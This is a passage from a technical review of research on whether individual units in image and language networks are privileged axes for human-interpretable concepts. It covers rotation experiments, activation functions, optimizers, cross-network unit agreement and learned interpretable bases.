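Both networks without an output ReLU had far fewer detectors than the ordinary ResNet-50 even before rotation. A count that starts near zero has little room to fall, so the modified ResNet-50's count could have stayed level because of a floor effect. Zhou and colleagues had used similar reasoning to explain why one of their AlexNets lost more detectors than the other.

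This problem is more serious when a layer has few detectors. Suppose 20 of a layer's 1,000 axes are detectors. Chance would make the count vary by about 4 or 5 from one random rotation to the next. A fall from 20 to 15 could go unnoticed, but an 80 percent fall, to 4, would stand out. If the layer started with only 5 detectors, an 80 percent fall would leave 1, which is hard to tell from chance variation.

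A floor effect can only hide a drop in the score, so it does not explain the rise in ConvNeXt. For the modified ResNet-50, a score without a detection cut-off, such as the sum of all IoU values, would help show whether a drop was hidden, because it also includes changes below 0.04.

Unless the training recipes explain the ordinary network's extra detectors, the ReLU must have produced them by changing the weights the network learned. Cutting off negative values cannot explain them on its own, because Network Dissection uses only a unit's highest 0.5 percent of values, and ReLU leaves positive values unchanged. A unit's mask is therefore almost the same before and after the ReLU, apart from small differences at the edges, where interpolation brings in neighbouring values that may be negative.

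This argument does not extend to rotated axes. A rotated axis adds up the values of many units, so it matters whether the ReLU has already removed the negative ones. One could measure this effect by rotating and scoring the ordinary ResNet-50 just before its output ReLU. If the drop were equally large there, it would have to come from the trained weights, not from the ReLU removing negative values. Godfrey and colleagues do not report this test.

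Removing the ReLU may also have changed more than the orientation of the features. If only the orientation had changed, the network without the ReLU should have about as many detectors before rotation as the ordinary network has after a full rotation. But Godfrey and colleagues write that networks without the ReLU have far fewer detectors "for a given basis", which suggests that the gap remains after rotation. In that case, removing the ReLU made concepts harder to detect along any single axis, whether that axis is a unit or a random mixture of units.

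### Results inside the residual blocks

Godfrey and colleagues also rotated and scored convolutional layers inside the residual blocks. In these layers, the share of detectors tended to rise with rotation, which they called surprising. They reported this result for the modified ResNet-50 in the main text and for both ResNets in the appendix.

The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a ReLU is enough to make units special, because the blocks also contain ReLUs. The symmetry theory only partly resolves this conflict. Godfrey and colleagues showed that their result for whole networks holds for residual networks at the end of a block but not inside it. Inside a block, some information bypasses the layer because s goes directly to the final sum. The layer's output therefore does not fully determine what the rest of the network does, and joining two networks at that point fails.

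However, this limit concerns joining networks. Each ReLU inside g still allows only reorderings and positive rescalings of its own units, which the appendix uses in its derivation. The axes at those ReLUs are as clearly distinguished from other directions as those of AlexNet's conv5.

The choice of layer might explain part of the result. The text does not specify which of a block's three convolutions the researchers scored, and the last one has no ReLU of its own before the final sum. If they scored that one, nothing in the modified network singles out its axes, so it would be unsurprising for the count to stay level. In the ordinary network, however, the output ReLU still follows the sum.

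None of this explains a rise, which requires units that match concepts less well than random axes do. Units can match this poorly if a layer spreads each concept very evenly across them. Suppose a concept's direction in a 256-unit layer has a weight of exactly 1/16, or about 0.06, on every unit, so that no unit stands out as a detector. After a random rotation, the concept's weights on the new axes are uneven, and the largest is typically about 0.18. The best rotated axis therefore overlaps with the concept almost three times as much as any unit did, and it may pass the detection cut-off that every unit failed. It is unknown whether the layers inside the blocks are like this, and Godfrey and colleagues do not explain the rise.

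### Untrained networks as controls

The opposite test would keep the activation function and leave out the training. Bau and colleagues did not rotate their untrained AlexNet, and no published study seems to have rotated an untrained image network and scored it with Network Dissection.

Such a test would have a clear baseline. If a layer's weights W are independent, normally distributed numbers, then QW has the same distribution as W for any rotation Q. So before the ReLU, an untrained layer's units are statistically identical to rotated axes and should match as many concepts on average. Since the ReLU barely changes a unit's mask, any drop in matches when the layer is rotated after the ReLU would come from the ReLU's removal of negative values. Comparing that drop with the one in a trained network would show how much training adds.

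Language models provide a partial substitute. In the 2026 comparison by de Varda and colleagues, rotation had no reliable effect on the agreement between models before training, and a small effect after training. But that study measured agreement rather than interpretability, and the vectors it rotated do not come directly from a ReLU.

Other studies compared trained and untrained networks without rotating them. *Look, Listen and Learn* (2017) took a pair of networks, one for video frames and one for sound, and counted how many of 34 human actions had at least one unit with a strong preference for them.

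| Preference required | Trained: vision, sound | Random weights: vision, sound |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10, 11 | 1, 1 |
| Lower | 23, 20 | 4, 3 |

Training therefore greatly increased the number of actions that single units respond to. But the trained networks were not tested in rotated form, so it is unclear whether the number increased as much for other directions.

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) found that clusters of activity in a layer were easier to interpret than the layer's single units. The same gap appeared in an untrained network, so part of a layer's interpretability pattern exists before training. Training mainly changed the kind of property that best predicted the network's responses, from low-level properties such as colour to image labels.

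#### Automated scores for random transformers

A more recent study shows how misleading a score can be without an untrained control. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, fitted sparse autoencoders to language models from the Pythia series with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

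- the ordinary trained model
- the model at the start of training, with its original random weights
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but keeping the trained vectors that represent each token (a word or piece of a word)
- a control that gives the trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so that its input has no consistent meaning

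The researchers sampled 100 directions for each autoencoder. A language model (Llama 3.1 70B) read text where a direction was active and wrote an explanation. It then received examples with certain tokens marked and judged, from the explanation alone, whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the direction. The score was the area under the curve (AUC) for these judgements.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Trained and randomised models were easier to tell apart by their scores when the models were small. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess games, in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones.

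The randomised and trained models differed more in their directions than in their scores. In the randomised models, a direction tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In the trained models, the responses spread over more tokens in later layers, which suggests more abstract features. A direction that responds only to the word "lamp" is easy to explain, but finding it requires no training, because the input already contains the word.

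Heap and colleagues suggest that text has a sparse structure that random networks preserve or even amplify. Their results show that a high interpretability score, even one well above chance, is not evidence of learning. The results do not bear directly on units, because an autoencoder can learn any direction in the space, but the same caution applies to the number of detectors in an unrotated layer.

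### Moving the preferred axes

If the activation function determines which axes become special, changing the function should change the axes. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports this result in small image autoencoders, whose activations clustered around the directions that Bird's activation functions singled out rather than around the units.

Bird's method takes two of the singled-out directions and rotates a cone through the plane that contains them. At each angle, it records the share of activation vectors inside the cone. This share rises and falls as the cone passes those two directions if the vectors cluster around them, and stays constant if the vectors have no preferred direction.

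In one example, the layer had 24 units and the activation function singled out 48 directions. A vector counted as inside the cone if it was within about 26 degrees of the centre (a cosine of at least 0.9). In 24 dimensions, a vector in a uniformly random direction has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of landing in such a cone. The share of vectors inside was very low before training. After training, it peaked at around 90 percent in some planes but stayed near zero in many others.

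To avoid other components that favour particular axes, Bird used plain gradient descent with momentum, normally distributed starting weights, and no normalisation or regularisation (techniques that limit overfitting). The activation function was therefore the only planned source of preferred axes. The clusters appeared only after training and only around those axes, so both training and the activation function were necessary to produce them.

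Bird's experiment complements the one by Godfrey and colleagues, who removed the preferred axes instead of moving them. The two experiments also measured different things. Bird measured clustering around an axis, which does not show that the axis matches a human concept, although he did find some units that responded to particular categories of image. His networks were also far smaller than AlexNet or ResNet-50.

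### The optimizer

Training can also favour some axes through the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Most evidence for this comes from the residual stream of transformers, where no activation function acts on the units directly. Some units there have values up to 20 times as large as those of the other units. Elhage and colleagues (2023) studied these outliers in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 units per vector.

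They measured how unevenly a vector spreads over its units by the kurtosis of its values,

average of (aᵢ − m)⁴ / (average of (aᵢ − m)²)²,

where the aᵢ are the vector's values and m is their mean. If a layer stores its features in random orientations, the values should look normally distributed, with a kurtosis of 3. A few very large values push it up. For example, a vector with one value of 20 and 1,279 values of 1 or −1 in equal measure has a kurtosis of about 73.

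The kurtosis in the real model was far above 3, but fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. As in the AlexNet experiment, rotation removed what distinguished the units. However, kurtosis does not involve concepts, so a unit can have extreme values without meaning anything to people.

To find the cause of the outliers, Elhage and colleagues replaced layer normalisation, which rescales each vector, with a version that works identically in any rotated basis. The outliers remained. They also trained a model that passed every vector through a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers' internal calculations. The outliers then appeared in the basis that the layers used internally and not in the stream itself. They took this as strong evidence against rounding errors as the cause, which left the optimizer Adam as the most likely cause.

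Caples and Neuhaus tested Adam directly in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* (2024). They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. The excess kurtosis (the kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed at about 0 with SGD. However, the SGD model needed around 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

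Adam probably does not explain the results in image networks. Godfrey and colleagues trained their modified ResNet-50 using SGD with momentum, which favours no axes, and rotation left its concept count roughly unchanged. The standard recipe for ConvNeXt uses AdamW, a version of Adam. If the ConvNeXt weights they downloaded came from that recipe, the optimizer favoured the network's units, yet those units matched fewer concepts than rotated axes did. A network can therefore have preferred axes without its units being more interpretable.

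### Dropout and batch normalisation

Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero at each training step, so that a network cannot rely too heavily on any one unit. Since it acts on each unit separately, it too depends on the basis, but its likely effect on alignment is less clear.

Suppose dropout removes each unit half the time and doubles the remaining ones to compensate. A feature of strength 1 that has its own unit then comes out at strength 0 or 2, an average squared error of 1. If the layer spreads the feature evenly over 256 units, its strength varies by about 1/16, an average squared error of 1/256. But dropout also makes the feature leak into the 255 directions at right angles to it, with an average squared error of 1/256 in each, so the total is again 1. Which arrangement dropout favours therefore depends on whether one large error disrupts later layers more than many small ones do.

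In 2017, Bau and colleagues trained an AlexNet without the dropout normally used in the fully connected layers after conv5. Compared with the standard network, it had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors in conv5, and its accuracy was slightly lower (49.2 percent, against about 50.0 percent). Dropout in later layers can therefore change which concepts conv5's units match, but the researchers did not rotate this network.

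The conjecture that batch normalisation lets a network rotate its axes during training is based on the idea that it "whitens" a layer's activations. Full whitening removes all correlations and gives every direction the same variance, so a rotation does not change these statistics. Batch normalisation, however, only equalises the variances of the individual units. If two units have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, a 45-degree rotation gives axes with variances of 1.5 and 0.5, which batch normalisation would rescale. It therefore treats the unit axes differently from other axes.

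The appendix by Godfrey and colleagues supports this conclusion. Adding batch normalisation before a ReLU lets the network rescale its units more freely but does not let it rotate them. Batch normalisation also does not entirely prevent concepts from aligning with units, since ResNet-50 uses it throughout and still loses detectors under rotation. The modified ResNet-50 probably kept its batch normalisation and, if so, this was not enough to align concepts with units without the output ReLU.

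Batch normalisation does seem to lower interpretability. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that adding it to all five convolutional layers of the baseline network reduced the class-specific information in single units, at similar accuracy. Rotating the AlexNet with batch normalisation would test the conjecture directly. If training had already turned its axes at random, another random rotation should hardly change the count. Bau and colleagues do not report such a test.

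### Neuron specialisation in small networks

Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) examined alignment in networks where they knew the features in advance. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, they trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons (units) on artificial data. Each input had 60 coordinates and belonged to one of 25 clusters. In each cluster, one coordinate indicated the cluster and another determined the correct output. The networks received no cluster labels.

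A neuron is specialised if its input weights w lie mostly on the two coordinates of one cluster, a and b. The researchers required

√(wₐ² + w_b²) / ‖w‖ ≥ 0.9,

which means that these two coordinates hold at least 81 percent of the squared weight. For comparison, a weight vector spread randomly over the 50 relevant coordinates has about 4 percent on any given pair, for a score of around 0.2. As a baseline, Abedsoltan and colleagues gave the neurons' weights random orientations, and practically none passed.

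The researchers also checked whether a specialised neuron was monosemantic, meaning that more than half of its squared activation came from its own cluster. The last column of the table is the product of their two percentages. ReGLU and SwiGLU are gated functions, which multiply two weighted sums after passing one of them through an activation function.

| Activation function | Active neurons | Specialised | Specialised and monosemantic |
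|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 10% |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 36% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 42% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 41% |
| Random orientations | – | 0% | 0% |

Neurons also specialised when the clusters' directions lay neither along single coordinates nor at right angles to one another. Training can therefore align individual neurons with meaningful parts of a problem far more than chance would. The activation function strongly affects how many neurons specialise.

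Unlike the ResNet comparison, the experiment cannot separate the effect of training from that of the activation function, because every network had an activation function that acts on each neuron separately. The data also consisted of well-separated clusters, which may favour specialisation more than photographs do. Alignment in the weights does not guarantee a selective response. With GELU, most active neurons specialised, but fewer than half of those responded mainly to their own cluster. Network Dissection measures only where a unit is active, so it could miss neurons that don't respond selectively, even though training had aligned their weights with a single cluster.

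## Whether networks themselves depend on the unit basis

Network Dissection scores units only against concepts that people have labelled, but a network might depend on its units even if nobody can name what they respond to. Researchers have tested this by rotating a layer and measuring how much accuracy the network loses, and by checking whether separately trained networks develop the same units. These tests use no concept labels, so the dispute over the scoring rule does not affect them.

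### The cost of a rotation before the ReLU

In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey and colleagues trained a Myrtle CNN, a simple five-layer network, to about 87 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then multiplied one layer's weights and biases by a random matrix, which changes the layer's values before they reach the ReLU. They froze that layer and all earlier ones, then retrained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. They called the resulting loss of accuracy the rotation penalty.

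The matrix was either a random rotation or a random reordering of the units combined with positive rescaling. A ReLU layer can compensate for reordering and rescaling, so the later layers could in principle recover completely from them, and any remaining drop in accuracy came from imperfect retraining. Over ten repetitions, random rotations reduced accuracy significantly more than reordering and rescaling did.

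This is compatible with the check by Zhou and colleagues, in which rotating pool5 barely reduced accuracy. They rotated the values after the ReLU, while Godfrey and colleagues rotated them before it. The lamp-and-grass example shows why the order matters. Suppose one patch gives the values (7, 0), a strong response to a lamp, and another gives (3, 3), a weaker response to both a lamp and grass.

| | Lamp only | Lamp and grass |
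|---|---|---|
| Original values | (7, 0) | (3, 3) |
| ReLU, then rotation | (4.2, −5.6) | (4.2, −0.6) |
| Rotation, then ReLU | (4.2, 0) | (4.2, 0) |

In the second row, the patches still differ, and the next layer's weighted sums can reverse the rotation. In the third row, the ReLU has made the patches identical, so no later layer can recover the difference.

A rotation before the ReLU also preserves some distinctions that the original layer would have discarded. The later layers could learn to use these instead and become just as accurate. The symmetry argument implies that the later layers cannot exactly undo the rotation for all inputs, but only an experiment can show how much accuracy the network loses.

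Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, ran a more demanding version of the test on a Myrtle CNN that classified 92 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They rotated its first layer before the ReLU, froze it and retrained the rest, then did the same with the second layer, and so on through the network. Accuracy fell markedly, and further with each additional layer. Accuracy also fell when they rotated and froze only one layer at a time, and it fell more for later layers.

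For comparison, Brown and colleagues froze the early layers at random weights and trained only the rest. This increased error about as much as rotating the trained layers did.

This is surprising because a rotated layer retains much of what it learned. If the layer calculated Wx before its ReLU, it now calculates QWx, where Q is the rotation. QWx has the same length as Wx for every input, so inputs that the trained layer amplified still produce long vectors, and inputs that it mapped close to zero still produce values near zero. The rotation changes only which weighted sums the ReLU cuts off at zero. If the layer then works no better than a random one, most of the benefit of its training must depend on those sums.

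The penalties apply only to weights that have already been trained. Random starting weights have no preferred orientation, so a network that started from different weights could have come to depend on different axes.

### Measuring whether two networks share units

If only one set of axes worked well, separately trained networks should all arrive at it. Testing this requires a score that ignores the order of the units but changes when a layer is rotated. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) introduced such a score, which also works for layers of different sizes.

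The researchers show both networks the same images and record each unit's responses. They then calculate the correlation rᵢⱼ between unit i of the first network and unit j of the second. The soft-matching score is

s = max Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ,

where Pᵢⱼ is the weight given to the match between the two units. The weights cannot be negative. If the layers have N and M units, the weights of each unit in the first layer must sum to 1/N, and those of each unit in the second to 1/M. For layers of equal size, the score is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing.

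The limits on the weights prevent a large layer from matching everything. In an example adapted from Khosla and Williams, network X has a lamp unit and a grass unit, network Y has a road unit and a dog unit, and network Z has all four. Units for the same thing have a correlation of 1, and all others have a correlation of 0. If every unit were paired with its best match, X and Y would both match Z perfectly although they have nothing in common. Under soft matching, X's lamp unit has a total weight of 1/2, but only 1/4 can go to Z's lamp unit. The other 1/4 must go to units with a correlation of 0. The same is true of the grass unit, so X and Z score 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5.

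Rotation lowers the score even though it changes no distances. Suppose two networks each have a lamp unit and a grass unit, which are uncorrelated and vary equally strongly. The networks score 1. After the 53-degree rotation from the earlier example, the first rotated axis has a correlation of 0.6 with the lamp unit and the second has the same correlation with the grass unit, so the score falls to 0.6. Halfway through the rotation, at α = 0.5, the score is 0.89.

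The score for two identical layers of 256 such units would fall from 1 to below 0.18 if one layer were randomly rotated, because the largest weight on a randomly rotated axis is typically about that size. In real layers, many units respond to related things, so a rotated axis can still resemble some unit fairly closely. The chance level is therefore the score after a full random rotation, rather than zero.

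### Agreement falls as the rotation grows

Khosla and Williams compared two copies of ResNet20, a small residual network, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. They applied partial rotations Q^α to one copy and measured its agreement with the other at each value of α, in both an early and a late layer. The copies agreed significantly better in the unit basis than in a random basis, and their agreement fell gradually as α grew.

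The same pattern appeared between networks with different designs, ResNet20 and VGG16. It also appeared between networks trained on different images, one on CIFAR-10 and the other on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

In the first layer, the effect can be seen by eye. Khosla and Williams plotted the 64 first-layer filters of an AlexNet, many of which detect edges at a particular angle. When they randomly rotated the basis, the edge patterns largely disappeared.

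Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether networks benefit from using the same axes. They trained 100 AlexNets and 80 Myrtle CNNs on CIFAR-10. They trained each network both to classify images and to make one of its layers either as similar as possible to the same layer of a reference network or as different as possible from it, as measured by soft matching. For every layer, the networks trained to match the reference were more accurate than those trained to differ from it, and the gap was larger in deeper layers.

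Srivastava and colleagues took this as support for the idea that privileged axes improve performance in networks with non-linear activation functions. But a network can also lower its soft-matching score by not learning the reference network's features in any basis, and a network that imitates a trained reference gets useful guidance about which features to learn. A stronger test would include a third group of networks trained to match a randomly rotated copy of the reference layer, which would have the same features on different axes.

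### Different runs do not arrive at the same units

Brown and colleagues concluded that networks do not converge to a unique basis, which seems to contradict these results. They paired the units of two networks one to one so as to maximise the total correlation, which for layers of equal size is essentially the soft-matching score.

Earlier work had suggested that very wide networks might learn the same units in a different order. Researchers had reordered one network's units to fit another's and averaged the two sets of weights. The averaged network worked better the wider the networks were, and on CIFAR-10 very wide networks produced an average nearly as accurate as the originals. If this happened because the units became more alike, the correlation between the two networks' units should also rise with width. Brown and colleagues widened ResNet20 to as much as 32 times its original width,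 but the correlation stayed almost constant, far below 1.

The averaged networks improved with width even when the researchers left the units in their original order. Averaging with random weights also reduced accuracy less in wide networks than in narrow ones. Brown and colleagues concluded that wide networks are more robust to noise, and that the success of averaging makes their units look more similar than they are.

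Training did not generally make the units more alike either. For all but the narrowest networks, two untrained networks had a higher correlation than two trained ones.

This result is compatible with the one by Khosla and Williams, because the two studies used different baselines. The following figures are hypothetical.

| Pair of networks | Agreement of units | Agreement after rotation | Difference |
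|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Trained | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Khosla and Williams compared the unit basis with rotated bases in trained networks, which corresponds to comparing 0.40 with 0.30. Brown and colleagues compared trained with untrained networks, which corresponds to comparing 0.40 with 0.50. Untrained networks can agree well in any basis if most of their units follow some simple property, such as brightness. Training may then lower overall agreement by making the units more varied, while increasing the part of the agreement that depends on the unit basis.

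De Varda and colleagues compared the language model Pythia-160M with a second copy trained from a different random starting point. The two copies were more similar than any other pair, with an average correlation of 0.30, but rotation lowered this correlation by about as much as it did in pairs of different models. The copies therefore had more in common overall, but the part of their similarity that depended on the unit basis was no larger.

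"Above chance" therefore means that the agreement is higher than after a random rotation. Real networks meet this condition, but they do not reach the correlation close to 1 that a unique basis would require.

Superposition is one possible reason for low agreement between the units of different networks. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025), researchers trained pairs of toy networks to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 units, starting from different random weights. Even when both networks stored the same features, they distributed them differently across their units. Almost no unit had a correlation of 0.5 or more with any unit in the other network. Low agreement between units therefore does not prove that two networks have learned different features.

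### Joining two networks

Godfrey and colleagues also found signs of partial agreement in a stitching test, in which they joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. The stitching penalty is the average accuracy of the two original networks minus the accuracy of the joined one.

Across 32 pairs of Myrtle CNNs, joining the two networks by only reordering and rescaling units worked fairly well at most ReLU layers, though an unrestricted linear map worked better. The method for finding the best order is approximate, so a better order might have narrowed the gap.

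Reordering and rescaling also did better than a map that passes only one direction to the second network, although that map has more adjustable weights. This comparison is weak evidence that units are special, because a map that discards every direction but one can hardly succeed. A stitch that reorders and rescales randomly rotated axes would be a more direct test.

Further tests gave less consistent results. In ResNet20, penalties were higher inside the residual blocks than at their ends, even with an unrestricted linear map. Inside the blocks, maps that could only reorder and rescale units did worse than maps that passed only a few directions. Penalties were also large in vision transformers. Godfrey and colleagues expected this because these networks have no activation function at the end of a block.

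Godfrey and colleagues also varied the activation function. LeakyReLU multiplies negative values by a fixed slope instead of setting them to zero. The symmetry argument predicts the same preferred axes as for ReLU at any slope except 1, where LeakyReLU leaves every value unchanged and the preference should disappear. Penalties were similar for small slopes, and the pattern across layers changed at a slope of 1. But accuracy dropped from about 89 percent with small slopes to 42 percent with a slope of 1, and they found the results difficult to interpret.

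Separately trained networks match much better if they share their early layers. Brown and colleagues trained one network, copied its first few blocks into a second, froze them, and trained the second network's remaining layers from new random weights. In ConvNeXt and in a vision transformer, sharing two blocks was enough to significantly raise the correlation between the two networks' units. In ConvNeXt, sharing blocks also made the networks easier to join directly, without reordering any units.

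They suspected that the residual connections, which carry values past each block, might pass the axes on from the early layers. To test this, they removed the ReLU after these connections in a ResNet-20, so that each block's output was a plain sum. This made little difference, so the absence of a ReLU on this path does not explain why the bases converge. The choice of axes in later layers evidently depends on the early layers.

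### A theory of why units agree

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that networks must share units under certain conditions. If two networks solve the same task, and their values just before the ReLU are related by a linear map plus a constant in two successive layers, then the units of the earlier layer must match.

The proof for ReLU uses the point where a unit switches on. Suppose the input changes gradually and a unit in network A rises from a negative value to a positive one. ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged, so the next layer's values suddenly change at a different rate when the unit crosses zero. A linear map cannot remove this kink, so network B must have a kink at the same input, and one of its own units must cross zero there. If the two units cross zero at exactly the same inputs, one must be a multiple of the other.

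The argument applies only to units that the task uses. A unit counts as used if some inputs fall on each side of its zero point and the next layer gives it a nonzero weight. If a task needs at least m used units, then at least m/d of the units in a layer of d units must match. For example, if a task needs 200 units, at least 78 percent of a 256-unit layer must match, but only 39 percent of a 512-unit layer. The minimum share of matching units that the theory guarantees therefore falls as the layer gets wider, which fits the finding by Brown and colleagues that extra width does not make units more alike.

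Real networks meet the conditions only approximately. Yamins and Nayebi reproduce measurements by Thobani and colleagues (2025) on AlexNet-like networks with different random starting points. A linear map from one network predicted the other's values well before each ReLU, but noticeably worse after it. Yamins and Nayebi interpret the drop as a sign that the networks really use the ReLUs to perform the task. The drop also suggests that the two networks' units don't match perfectly, because the ReLU would treat perfectly matched units in the same way and the prediction should not get worse.

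The theorem also covers the units inside a transformer's blocks, but not the residual stream, so it doesn't explain the small preference for the unit basis that de Varda and colleagues measured in the stream. They suggest that an axis of the stream may inherit the preferences of a few units inside the blocks if those units supply most of its input.

### Comparisons with brains

Neuroscientists similarly debate whether single neurons matter or only the activity of a whole population. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for shared axes in recordings from several brain systems and in convolutional networks. They found that axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brains and networks that process the same kind of input.

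Khosla and colleagues also report that these axes require fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages, and that they improve generalisation under biologically realistic constraints. Artificial networks have no physical wiring, so the reduced wiring may explain the axes of brains better than those of AlexNet.

De Varda and colleagues compared 12 language models with brain scans of people reading sentences. They matched each voxel, a small volume of brain tissue, to the most similar unit of a model. A full random rotation of the model reduced the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. The correlations are very low, but rotation reduced them in all 12 models in both experiments. A voxel contains many neurons, so the result does not show that single neurons correspond to single units.

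### Axes that matter but have no name

A network can depend on its unit basis without its units matching human concepts. Suppose one unit responds to lamps and cats, another to grass and buses, and later layers combine these units with others to tell the four apart. Applying a rotation before the layer's ReLU would disrupt those later layers just as it would if each unit responded to one thing. Agreement between networks does not require units that match human concepts either, since the proof by Yamins and Nayebi depends on where a unit crosses zero, not on what it responds to.

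As far as Khosla and Williams can tell, most units in the hidden layers of real networks have no clear meaning, yet still matter for performance. They see soft matching's ability to compare such units without labels as an advantage.

Rotation penalties alone therefore cannot explain the loss of unique detectors. Researchers also measured the penalties in small CIFAR-10 networks, but counted detectors in AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, which were trained on much larger photographs. No published study seems to have measured both in the same image network. Doing so could show whether the layers that lose the most accuracy under rotation also lose the most detectors.

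## How units compare with learned directions

The rotation experiment compares units with randomly drawn axes. A layer may also contain directions that match human concepts better than its units do. If so, training has only partly aligned concepts with units.

### Directions chosen with labels

The most direct way to find better directions is to use the concept labels. Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi did this in *Net2Vec*, mainly with an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each of 682 Broden concepts with pixel labels, they compared a layer's best single unit with a learned combination of all its units. The combination gives each unit k a weight wₖ and marks every location where

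Σₖ wₖ · [unit k is above its activation threshold] > 0.

The bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The researchers chose the weights and the best unit on one part of Broden and calculated the IoU on another. In a separate task, they used each unit's average value over an image to predict whether the image contained the concept.

| Share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best unit | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
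|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating the concept | 92% | 87% | 84% | 82% | 76% |
| Recognising that it is present | 88% | 90% | 85% | 88% | 88% |

A single unit is a combination with one non-zero weight, so the best weights cannot score lower than the best unit on the images used to choose them. When a combination did score lower than the best unit, Fong and Vedaldi found that the concept had very few example images or covered less than 1 percent of the image on average, which made the weights hard to learn. On average, combinations improved the scores two- to fourfold in networks trained with labels and five- to sixfold in networks trained without them.

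Concepts still seemed partly aligned with individual units. In conv5, combinations located parts and materials best with only 8 of the 256 units, and objects with 16. In a randomly oriented direction, the 16 largest weights account for only about a third of the total squared weight, so a concept with no relation to the unit axes would probably need more units. For 82 percent of the concepts, the units that scored well on their own also tended to get larger weights in the combination.

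Many units also responded to several concepts. One conv5 unit responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. Some units were the best match for dozens of concepts, while many others were the best match for none.

A random rotation does not affect how well a learned direction can recognise a concept, because, as in the retraining check, adjusted weights can exactly undo it. The rotation that removed 80 percent of conv5's unique detectors therefore left the best direction for every concept intact. (This does not hold for the task of locating concepts, because *Net2Vec* applies the activation thresholds before it combines the units.)

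However, labels make it easier to find a direction, whether or not the network uses it. Shi and colleagues rank a successful classifier of this kind near the bottom of their scale of evidence about features, because it shows only that a property can be read from the layer.

### A rotation chosen without labels

Doumanoglou and colleagues looked for better axes without using labels. They required the new axes to be at right angles to one another, so the result is a rotation of the unit basis, possibly combined with a reflection.

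Their search relies on the fact that a small patch of an image usually shows only one object. A patch of a car is not also a patch of sky. If each axis detects one concept, only a few axes should be clearly active at any location. For axis i with weights wᵢ and a location with vector x, they calculate

yᵢ = σ((wᵢ · x − bᵢ) / Mᵢ),

where bᵢ is a learned threshold, Mᵢ sets how gradual the transition is, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. An axis is "on" if yᵢ is close to 1.

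The search minimises the entropy −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ, where qᵢ = yᵢ / Σⱼ yⱼ is axis i's share of the total. Entropy is low when one axis accounts for almost all of the total. Because it depends only on the shares, it is also low when all the values are near zero but one is much larger than the others. A confidence term, −Σ qᵢ log₂ yᵢ, keeps the search from favouring that case. The following values are for two hypothetical axes at one location.

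| y₁, y₂ | Entropy | Confidence term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 0.95, 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.095, 0.005 | 0.29 | 3.61 |

The search weights the confidence term 2.5 times as heavily as the entropy, so the middle row scores best. Another term penalises axes that are almost never on, and the last rewards a wide margin between on and off.

Doumanoglou and colleagues justify keeping the learned directions at right angles with the example of "car" and "red". If the two directions were less than 90 degrees apart, the vector of a car would also count as somewhat red, although the concepts are independent. Concepts that exclude each other could be more than 90 degrees apart, but only slightly in a large layer, because 256 directions cannot all be more than about 90.2 degrees from one another. Right angles do not suit concepts that tend to occur together, such as a car and its door.

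They also measured the angles between 660 directions that they had trained with labels in two layers of 512 units. The angles averaged 86 and 88 degrees, which they took as support for the constraint. This is weak support, because random directions in 512 dimensions are also almost always close to 90 degrees apart.

#### Scores by network

Doumanoglou and colleagues compared the learned axes with the units on two scores. S¹ is the sum of all the axes' IoU values, and S² counts only the best axis for each concept. The table shows how the learned basis scored relative to the unit basis, with and without the penalty for unused axes.

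| Network | Penalty for unused axes | S¹ | S² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, trained on Places365 | no | much lower | slightly higher |
| ResNet18, trained on Places365 | yes | much higher | clearly higher |
| VGG16, trained on ImageNet | no | much lower | lower |
| VGG16, trained on ImageNet | yes | much higher | about the same |

They also report that the full method finds a more interpretable basis than the units for an AlexNet trained on Places365 and a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. The AlexNet result is the closest to the rotation experiment, in which Zhou and colleagues found fewer unique detectors after each random rotation of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on the same dataset. With the full method, a chosen rotation of the last layer with a spatial grid raised the scores instead.

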